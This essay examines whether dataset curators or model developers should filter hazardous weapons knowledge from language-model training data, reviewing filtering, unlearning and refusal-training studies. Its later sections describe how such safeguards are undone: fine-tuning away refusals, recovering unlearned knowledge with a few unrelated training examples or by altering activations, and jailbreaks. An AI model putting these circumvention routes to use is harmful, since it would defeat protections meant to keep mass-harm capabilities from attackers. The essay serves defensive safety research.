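# Should hazardous knowledge be filtered out by dataset curators or by model developers?

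## Who could remove hazardous knowledge from training data?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developer trains it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from web pages, and the network learns many of the facts in that text. A few of those facts are hazardous knowledge, which is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as weapon-related biology or a working software exploit (code that breaks into a computer system through a flaw). The category has no clear boundary, and much of it overlaps with dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, the same virology paper can help a vaccine designer and an attacker. Policy documents group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

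Dataset curators and model developers could both remove hazardous text before a model learns from it. A curator collects, cleans and publishes data for others to train on. A developer chooses the training data for a particular model, trains the model, and releases it or serves it to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but hard to apply to very large datasets. Filtering is expensive, filters make mistakes, and the quality of the dataset can suffer.

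### From a web page to a model's answer

Suppose a virology laboratory posts a method online that would interest both weapon-makers and vaccine researchers. The laboratory has the first chance to keep the method out of training data. It can leave out the sensitive steps or list the page in robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) to stay away. Website owners do use such controls, but for other reasons. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported on a trade body that wants its members' articles out of Common Crawl, the largest public web archive, on copyright grounds. A laboratory that wants other scientists to find its methods has little reason to do the same.

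That archive is Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its November 2026 archive alone holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 TiB of uncompressed content. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, which found that developers had trained at least 64% of them on filtered versions of Common Crawl data. The crawler ranks websites by how closely the rest of the web links to them, regardless of what their pages are about. Staff intervene against spam but little else.

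Common Crawl deliberately leaves it to users to classify content. In an interview for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), its director argued that a researcher measuring hate speech in some country needs the hate speech to be in the archive. The director said that anyone who wanted to change what a language model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

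Material is difficult to remove from a web crawl once the crawl has been published. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to press criticism over publishers' removal requests, Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it drops the addresses from later crawls and hides them in its search tools. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) write in *DataComp-LM* that Common Crawl periodically redacts its archives, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Even if it can redact them, Common Crawl cannot delete the copies that other people have already downloaded.

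Raw crawls are full of menus, error messages and duplicates, so curators discard much of the text to make cleaned corpora for training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the web part of *Dolma* (2024) from 25 Common Crawl snapshots. The first cleaning step, which selects text by language and drops repeated paragraphs, removed 84.2% of the content. Li and colleagues extracted a pool of 240 trillion tokens from ten years of crawls and cut it down to DCLM-Baseline, a training set of 3.8 trillion. Hugging Face's FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) includes only text that is in the public domain or openly licensed.

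Curators already discard most of the web, but they filter for language, length, repetition and quality, and rarely for hazard. Li and colleagues filtered out some malicious web addresses and gave sensitive content no special treatment. Even cruder material than virology gets through. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports hate speech and misinformation in web-scale datasets including FineWeb. A clear, well-edited methods page in English will probably pass every filter, since it resembles the writing that a quality filter is meant to keep.

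Even careful filtering would have to be repeated. New web crawls come out every month, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes how someone who re-registers an expired web address can put new content into a dataset the next time a curator updates it.

When a curator removes hazardous material from a corpus, the removal affects everyone who trains on that corpus. This reach is the main attraction of filtering early, but it also worries people. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that whoever filters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

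The developer then combines public corpora with its own data, usually without making the process public. Li and colleagues note that even downloadable models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma come with only a coarse description of their training data, if any. Baack reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, so some of their text never passes through a public curator.

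Ai2's Olmo 3 is an exception, because Ai2 published the training data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and filtered them by length, symbols, spam, adult sites and language, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion went into the final mix, where they make up 76.1% of the tokens. Another 13.6% comes from scientific PDFs that Ai2 gathered with its own crawler, starting from academic sites. A curator could therefore remove a page describing a virology method from a public web corpus, and a developer, the only one who sees the whole mix, could bring the same method back in a PDF.

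A developer also has finer controls. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and could raise or lower each bin's share of the mix. A developer with such controls won't necessarily use them to filter out information about weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers filters for personal data and sexual content, and lists detection of "individual harms" among the plans for future training data.

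Pretraining is the long first stage in which the model learns from this mix. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 45 days on up to 1,024 processors. After that, deleting the virology page from the data would not change the model. Whatever the model learned from the page is stored somewhere among its billions of numerical parameters, called weights. A developer who regrets including the page must either train again without it or try to alter the finished model.

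Pretraining is followed by a shorter stage called midtraining, which some researchers call annealing. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data such as code and mathematics. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. The stage deserves its own check despite its small size, because a developer who raises the share of technical text can reintroduce hazardous knowledge that an earlier filter removed.

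Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions. In deployment, someone asks about the laboratory's method, and the model may or may not answer. The dataset curator is not involved in either stage.

The curator and the developer are often the same people. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a corpus called the Pile and trained its Pythia models on it, and Ai2 publishes Dolma and trains Olmo. Kandpal and colleagues include staff of EleutherAI, Ai2 and Hugging Face. Baack found that the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl came from model builders, who made them as a step towards training a model, had limited time for filtering, and did not update their filters after publication. He proposes intermediaries dedicated to filtering. The useful distinction is between publishing data for others to train on and choosing data for one's own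 model.

### What each measure does

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material from the corpus before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example, in which a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford filtered the DCLM dataset and then trained on it. The filter searches each document for words from a blocklist. It can remove documents with two or more hits outright, or pass them to a small classifier that judges whether the text is really about the unwanted subject. Such filtering partly works. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, explains the inherent difficulty that removing all dual-use science would ruin a model for legitimate medical and security work.

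Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or cannot use it. A developer might train the model further on text that overwrites the knowledge, or alter the parts of the model that retrieve it. Unlearning is appealing because it needs no new pretraining run. The Frontier Model Forum still classed it as exploratory in 2025, since a small amount of further training may bring the knowledge back.

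Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. The developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. Users can sometimes bypass this training with a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises the request or breaks it into steps that look harmless.

Deployment safeguards work while the model is in use. Classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, and a developer can also verify who its users are and give some of them more access than others. Developers can combine these measures with filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes offering the public a filtered model and keeping a fully capable one for trusted users.

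### Testing for dangerous knowledge with harmless questions

To check whether hazardous knowledge has been removed, researchers test what the model knows. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be hazardous, so most researchers use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its biology section has about 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects that border on the dangerous ones: virology, reverse genetics, viral vectors, and the history of bioterrorism. One question asks which viral vector can efficiently carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), WMDP's creators reviewed the questions and removed operationally sensitive information before release.

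The assumption is that a model ignorant of the neighbouring material will also be ignorant of the hazardous material. Because the stand-in is not dangerous, researchers can discuss their data and results fairly openly, a benefit that EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post mentions. But the stand-in is a rough measure. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it tests factual knowledge, not the ability to carry anything out. They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while blind guessing would score 25%. They addressed this partly by dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

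### Why open weights raise the stakes

A closed-weight model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. If the model turns out to contain hazardous knowledge, the developer can block the topic, watch for people asking about it, or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot see what people do with their copies and cannot recall them.

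Users can then remove or undo most of the measures above. Someone who runs the model themselves can simply leave out the classifier. They can also train away refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. The amount of further training needed to undo a safeguard is called its tamper resistance, and O'Brien and colleagues write that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid the techniques that existed before theirs. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that later training can rapidly reverse unlearning, while filtering the pretraining corpus offers greater resistance. EleutherAI says that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only where users go through interfaces the developer monitors.

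For an open-weight model, the choice of training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after the weights are released. The protection is incomplete, because a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user pastes into the prompt. A developer that keeps its weights closed has more chances to correct a mistake, so it depends less on how a curator filtered the data years earlier.

### Three questions in one

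Asking whether curators or developers should do the filtering runs together three questions that may have different answers.

Dataset curators and model developers can both remove hazardous material. Deletion by a curator affects every model trained on that dataset, although a developer who wants the missing text can go back to the raw crawl or buy it elsewhere. A developer can filter all the data used to train its own model, but this does not protect against models from other developers.

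The direct way to test whether removal worked is to train one model with the material and another without it, then compare them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Counting deleted documents isn't enough, since a model may piece a dangerous capability together from harmless-looking sources. Training models for the comparison takes money and equipment. Li and colleagues estimate that a single run at the largest scale in the DCLM testbed takes 7,300 hours of processor time. A curator that trains no models has to rely on others to find out whether its filtering worked. Outsiders are also poorly placed to judge developers' filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

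Common Crawl's director leaves it to the archive's users to classify its content, but Baack argues that Common Crawl and model builders share responsibility for failures. Baack also argues that anyone who insists on training on such sources should discuss how much harmful content is tolerable and who deals with the consequences. The developer of an open-weight model can no longer control it after releasing it.

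## Does filtering before training keep a model ignorant, and what does it cost?

Filtering can keep a small language model largely ignorant of a chosen body of facts, and it takes little computing power. Its effect on the largest models is less clear because developers have published almost nothing at that scale. In early 2026, two people who had worked on filtering disagreed publicly about whether filtering is worth the loss to science.

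### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of such a filter, which targeted biology closely related to weapons work. They started from a collection compiled by WMDP's creators. It holds 24,453 papers on that kind of biology, including some used to write the WMDP test's questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology.

The first stage is a blocklist. The team gave 15,231 of the worrying papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and had it pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then judged whether each term, taken alone, was related to biological risk. To exclude terms common throughout biology, the team kept only those with at least 40% of their appearances in the worrying papers. That left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "bioinformatics".

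A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus with no further check. The filter kept 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents this way.

On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it should have, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subjects. A second stage can recover some of the wrongly flagged documents.

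For that stage the team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert labels were on scientific papers, but hazardous facts can also appear in lecture transcripts or exams. The team therefore had a Llama model rewrite papers in those forms and another Llama model label about 75,000 web documents. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and estimates how likely each chunk is to be on the target subject. If the estimate for any chunk is above 0.0105, the filter removes the whole document, even if the classifier rates it as very probably harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages would have removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

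Building the classifier and running both filtering stages over all the training data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. That share should shrink for larger models, because the compute for filtering depends on the size of the corpus, while the compute for training also grows with the size of the model. Testing whether the filter worked is the expensive part. Each model took about five days to train on 128 processors, and the contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000.

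### What the filtered models had lost

The team trained its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with a large share of scientific papers. They added the extra science so that the unfiltered model would learn some biology that filtering could keep out of the others.

The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and deleted everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but added the classifier for midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Besides the two main models trained with these filters, the team trained one with both the blocklist and the classifier applied throughout. The team trained all the models on the same number of tokens.

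O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on two versions of WMDP's biology section. The first has the 868 multiple-choice questions left after they dropped the guessable ones. The second doesn't show the model the options. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers and count the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

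| Model | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU (general exam questions) | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, the filtered models scored 9 to 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so they kept about half of its advantage over guessing. Some of what remained is probably test-taking skill, since the strongly filtered model still got 49% right on the 405 questions that the team had dropped as guessable.

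The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the team further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

Filtering barely lowered scores on the general tests. The weak filter even seems to have raised them, but most of that gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. It's hard to see why removing virology would do that. I would not read much into differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table either.

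Some of the deleted documents look harmless. O'Brien and colleagues sampled documents that the more careful two-stage filter had removed from the midtraining data, and found a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about making software hard to reverse-engineer. A model could lose much ordinary writing about the pandemic without any of these tests showing it. The team thinks better classifiers can solve the precision problem, and accepts that its filters may have changed the models in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

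### Anthropic's 33%

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on text about all four kinds of CBRN weapon. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The one that needed the least computing power searched for names on a list of things that call for caution. A more elaborate one trained a model on harmful text and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The two most accurate relied on a "constitution" of written rules about what counts as harmful. One had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against the rules, and the other fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

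The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and a version of it without refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. On this material the Sonnet classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96 and the small model 0.94. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its catches that are really harmful, and 1 is perfect.)

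Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the small model scanned everything. The team also tried having Sonnet check the documents the small model flagged, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The team learned only by training a model that the classifier they had expected to work best made the filter worse, so a curator that trains no models would have published the worse dataset.

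With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction. The figure comes from comparing each score with the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing by one third, or 2.9 percentage points. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41% if both scores were at the edges of their margins.

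Subtracting the chance score is correct, since guessing alone scores 25%. But it makes a small change sound large when the starting score is low. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 33.7%, so it had little of this knowledge to begin with. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50% of the advantage over chance on multiple-choice questions, starting from a model with more of this knowledge.

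At the chosen setting, performance did not drop significantly on tests of harmless abilities in prose, code, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy. When the team made the filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

### Removing words instead of documents

Both teams deleted whole documents, which discards useful text if only one paragraph in a long article is hazardous. This approach can also miss short passages in the documents it keeps. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French because some of those pages quoted a sentence or two of it.

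In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed labels for single tokens, which nobody had. They made them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 components that respond to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then labelled neighbouring tokens on weaker evidence, so that all of "insert the catheter" gets the label and not just the last word. Labelling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so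 they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels.

They then tried two ways of using it. In the first, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the second, a blank placeholder replaces them. When token filtering and document filtering did equal damage to the model's knowledge of medicine, token filtering did less damage to its knowledge of biology.

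Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as wasted computing power. After training with placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in more distant subjects. Their written answers were also poor, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

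Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This is the best public evidence on scale, and it is encouraging, but frontier models are much larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unknown whether larger models need more extensive filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the trend carries over to biological sequences.

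How well filtering works also depends heavily on the accuracy of the labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious and relying on a large model to learn the harmless material from what remains, but this lowers performance in all areas.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats getting good labels at scale as the main difficulty and examines a different approach, in which the developer steers whatever the model learns from flagged text into a designated set of parameters. Some of what the model learns from unflagged harmful text ends up there too. In earlier experiments, this kind of method still worked when only half of the harmful examples had labels. Steering and loss masking both happen during training, so a curator can only supply the labels.

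### Facts are easier to remove than attitudes

Two other teams filtered out toxic or generally harmful text and got nearly the opposite result.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for safety and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on only the safest part. They then gave this model and an unfiltered one the same safety training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The unfiltered model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the filtered one with 43.8%. The team, who conclude that "Safety is not about censorship," got better results by adding text. Rewriting unsafe pages to explain the danger lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why certain things are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

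Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and added toxic text to the training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a clean web corpus plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. With 10% toxic data, a model's toxicity score on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100, but the model was easier to correct. The researchers steered both models, which means shifting their internal activity away from toxicity as they generate text. Light steering lowered the clean model's score to 36 and the toxic model's to 16. A common form of post-training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on the toxic model, which scored 27 afterward, compared with 39 for the clean one. Beyond 10% toxic data, the benefit for steering began to shrink. Li and colleagues think a model trained on very little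 toxic text never forms a distinct concept of toxicity, so suppressing toxicity disturbs unrelated things.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for virology but backfires for abuse because virology requires more precise information. A model can insult someone, or agree to help with a crime, using language it has picked up from anywhere. But it can't state which mutation lets a virus spread through the air unless it has learned that particular fact, which few documents contain. To test the idea, they attacked Maini and colleagues' filtered model. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than the unfiltered one, and a prompt full of bad examples made it misbehave more easily.

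Rathi and Radford's results on refusals fit this explanation. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. It only has to detect unfamiliar words to do this, whereas spotting abuse requires recognizing when familiar words are put to hostile use. The model trained on document-filtered data, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one part of the removed subject and forbid another.

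I find the distinction persuasive, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and the studies behind it differ in model size, data and tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly reports that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Curators therefore need to justify a hate-speech filter separately from a weapons filter. Removing abusive text from a corpus may even make the resulting model harder for developers to correct.

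### The dispute of early 2026

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in early 2026 why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that nobody would need to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model never learned the material.

But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, Wei wrote, the model's abilities in those areas changed relatively little. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei expected success to require removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering training data to become less effective as models do more of their own research with search tools and rely less on memory. Anthropic had tried filtering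 what the tools return, but that did not give enough assurance either. The company preferred classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, because it can update them when a new attack appears. Wei did not rule out filtering training data on subjects with few beneficial uses.

Wei's comments do not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' upbeat report from a few months earlier. A drop from 33.7% to 30.8% removes a third of the advantage over guessing, but it is also a relatively small effect. Wei gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the comments refer to that experiment or to later ones.

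Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, replied in a personal capacity, welcoming the account but wanting to know much more before drawing conclusions from it. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, and how much harmless knowledge the model had lost relative to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether the company had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

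O'Brien's question about replacement data seems to me the most important. Something has to replace the documents that a filter removes. In O'Brien's experience, using extra general biology restores most of the harmless knowledge lost to filtering. Chen and colleagues drew their replacements from a larger pool of documents and do not mention favouring biology. If Anthropic did the same in the experiments Wei described, part of the loss of scientific knowledge may come from the choice of replacement data rather than from the filter.

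O'Brien also supported having two versions, a filtered model for the public and a fuller one for registered scientists. Rathi and Radford propose the same split and think it is practical because a developer could add the dual-use material back fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch.

The argument about search tools is harder to answer. A filtered model can still use hazardous text that it finds, so a developer must monitor what it looks up. The same monitoring would catch much of what an unfiltered model remembers from training, so filtering adds less. Two replies partly answer this argument. First, a person who can find a document with a search tool could have read it without the model, so the model gives them less of an advantage. Second, as Rathi and Radford point out, a model that has to look up information and reason through it leaves more for classifiers to inspect.

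Neither reply implies that filtering is essential for a closed-weight model. O'Brien stressed that open-weight models, which nobody monitors, are a different case. Wei was writing about large closed models and O'Brien had experimented on small ones meant for open release, so they may disagree less than they seem to. The published results on small open-weight models support O'Brien. Neither side has published comparable results for large models with web search, and Wei's account is the only report from someone with access to that kind of work.

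### What the tests leave open

Even for small models, the evidence rests heavily on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that can overstate or understate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by teaching their models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the worrying papers with wrong facts and added the results to the midtraining data. This often raised the models' WMDP scores, when it should have lowered them or left them unchanged. The team suspects that text resembling biology was enough to make the models better at guessing.

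The filter also shares a source with the test, because O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist from papers that WMDP's creators had collected and, in some cases, used to write the questions. Such a filter should do well on that test but may do less well on a hazardous subject for which no one has compiled papers. A curator who wants to cover the whole field would have to compile them first.

The models were also weak. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full WMDP biology section, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size. A stronger model may be able to infer what was filtered out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data, and asks whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that passed a filter. A developer may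 not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run.

None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of software exploits. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to let cybersecurity text through, as an example of material outside its target. The trade-off may be harsher in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that has never read about common security flaws is likely to write code that contains them, and many of its users will put that code online without checking it. A filter could perhaps keep advice on avoiding flaws and drop the exploitation techniques that most programmers never need, such as ways around an operating system's automatic protections.

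## Can unlearning and refusal training do the job afterwards?

A developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model can train the model to withhold it. This helps much more with a closed-weight model, which attackers can only prompt, than with an open-weight model, which they can also train. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly restored supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training, sometimes on text unrelated to the subject. A model trained on filtered data withstands more of this training, but someone who already has the filtered-out documents can train it on them for about $50.

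### What each method changes in a model

Refusal training changes which answers a model gives. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, points out that these ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong.

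Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making it more likely to give the better one. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model to refuse hazardous questions, so that they could compare it with unlearned models. They had GPT-4 write questions from the papers that WMDP's creators had collected. For hazardous questions, the better answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the worse was the correct answer. For harmless questions, they swapped the two.

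Unlearning has the more ambitious goal of producing a model indistinguishable from one trained without the hazardous material. Perfect filtering would produce that model directly. Unlearning starts with a model already trained on the material and uses two collections of text, a forget set on the hazardous subject and a retain set covering what the model should keep.

WMDP's creators published the best-known method for hazardous knowledge, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the test in 2024. While a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them on to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to make this quantity small:

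L = (average over forget set) ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × (average over retain set) ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) denotes the model's activations on a text x, and h₀(x) those of a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u has length one and a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and c scales it. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and α sets the weight of the second term.

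The first term pulls the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u, which leaves later layers little useful information. The second term penalises any change in how the model represents harmless text. Without it, training could minimise the first term by turning the activations for all text into noise. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a later variant that adjusts c to the size of the activations being displaced.

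The formula has no term for the facts. A model can make L small by learning to detect the subject and scramble its own activations in response. The parts of the network that hold the facts may stay mostly unchanged.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is closer to DPO, but uses only the rejected answer from each pair. It makes hazardous answers less likely without specifying what should replace them.

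Circuit breaking also works on activations. O'Brien and colleagues, who used it as their main comparison for filtering, describe training the model to keep its activations for harmless text unchanged while turning those for harmful text at right angles to the original ones. This should scramble any knowledge the model encodes as particular directions. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted answers and trains the model to withhold them anyway.

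### The knowledge was still there

Łucki and colleagues applied three of these methods to the same open-weight model, Zephyr-7B, or used an already protected version where one had been published. They then trained each protected model on ten examples from the retain set. That set excludes the hazardous subject by design, so these examples could not have taught the model virology.

| Method | WMDP biology after the method | WMDP biology after ten unrelated examples | General knowledge (MMLU) after the method |
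| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

The RMU model regained 92% of the score it had lost, the refusing model 80% and the NPO model 66%. NPO was the most resistant, but it had lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points. After training on 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models had recovered completely. The team also restored the RMU model's full score without any training, by altering its activations as it ran. They traced the lost performance to 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the refusing model.

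The refusing model had the lowest WMDP score before the attack, although refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge. Its score was lowest even though the researchers tried to get around refusals by taking whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability. So a model can score near 25% and still contain the knowledge. A developer who reports only that score has not shown that the knowledge is gone, and trying to recover it is a better test.

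Unlearning beat refusal training in one respect: the researchers could read many correct answers from the middle layers of the refusing model, but scored close to chance with the RMU model. RMU's creators had designed it for models that attackers can reach only through prompts, and had found that further training on the forget set could undo it.

Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and found that other removed facts came back too, even when the two sets of facts were not directly related. An attacker might therefore need only part of the removed material.

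### Later methods mostly slow the return

Models have become better at resisting malicious prompts. Developers now use adversarial training, in which they invent attacks on a model and train it to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that success rates for one family of attacks, prompt injection, had been falling slightly from model to model. Attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, and one crowd-sourced study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

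Some newer unlearning methods also resist prompt-based attacks well. *BLADE* (2026) tested its method on Llama models with one and three billion parameters, using a standard set of invented facts rather than hazardous knowledge. The method resisted rephrased questions, jailbreaks, and attempts to identify the model's training text. It performed worse once attackers could fine-tune the model on the forgotten data. A developer that serves a closed model could accept that weakness, as long as nobody steals the weights.

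Several papers from 2026 try to make unlearning harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested the unlearning method RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered accuracy to 28.7%, but further training raised it back to 54.6%. With an add-on meant to make unlearning more robust, further training still raised accuracy from 28.0% to 50.5%. The add-on helped more in preserving general knowledge, on which the model scored 64.1% with it and 52.8% without it.

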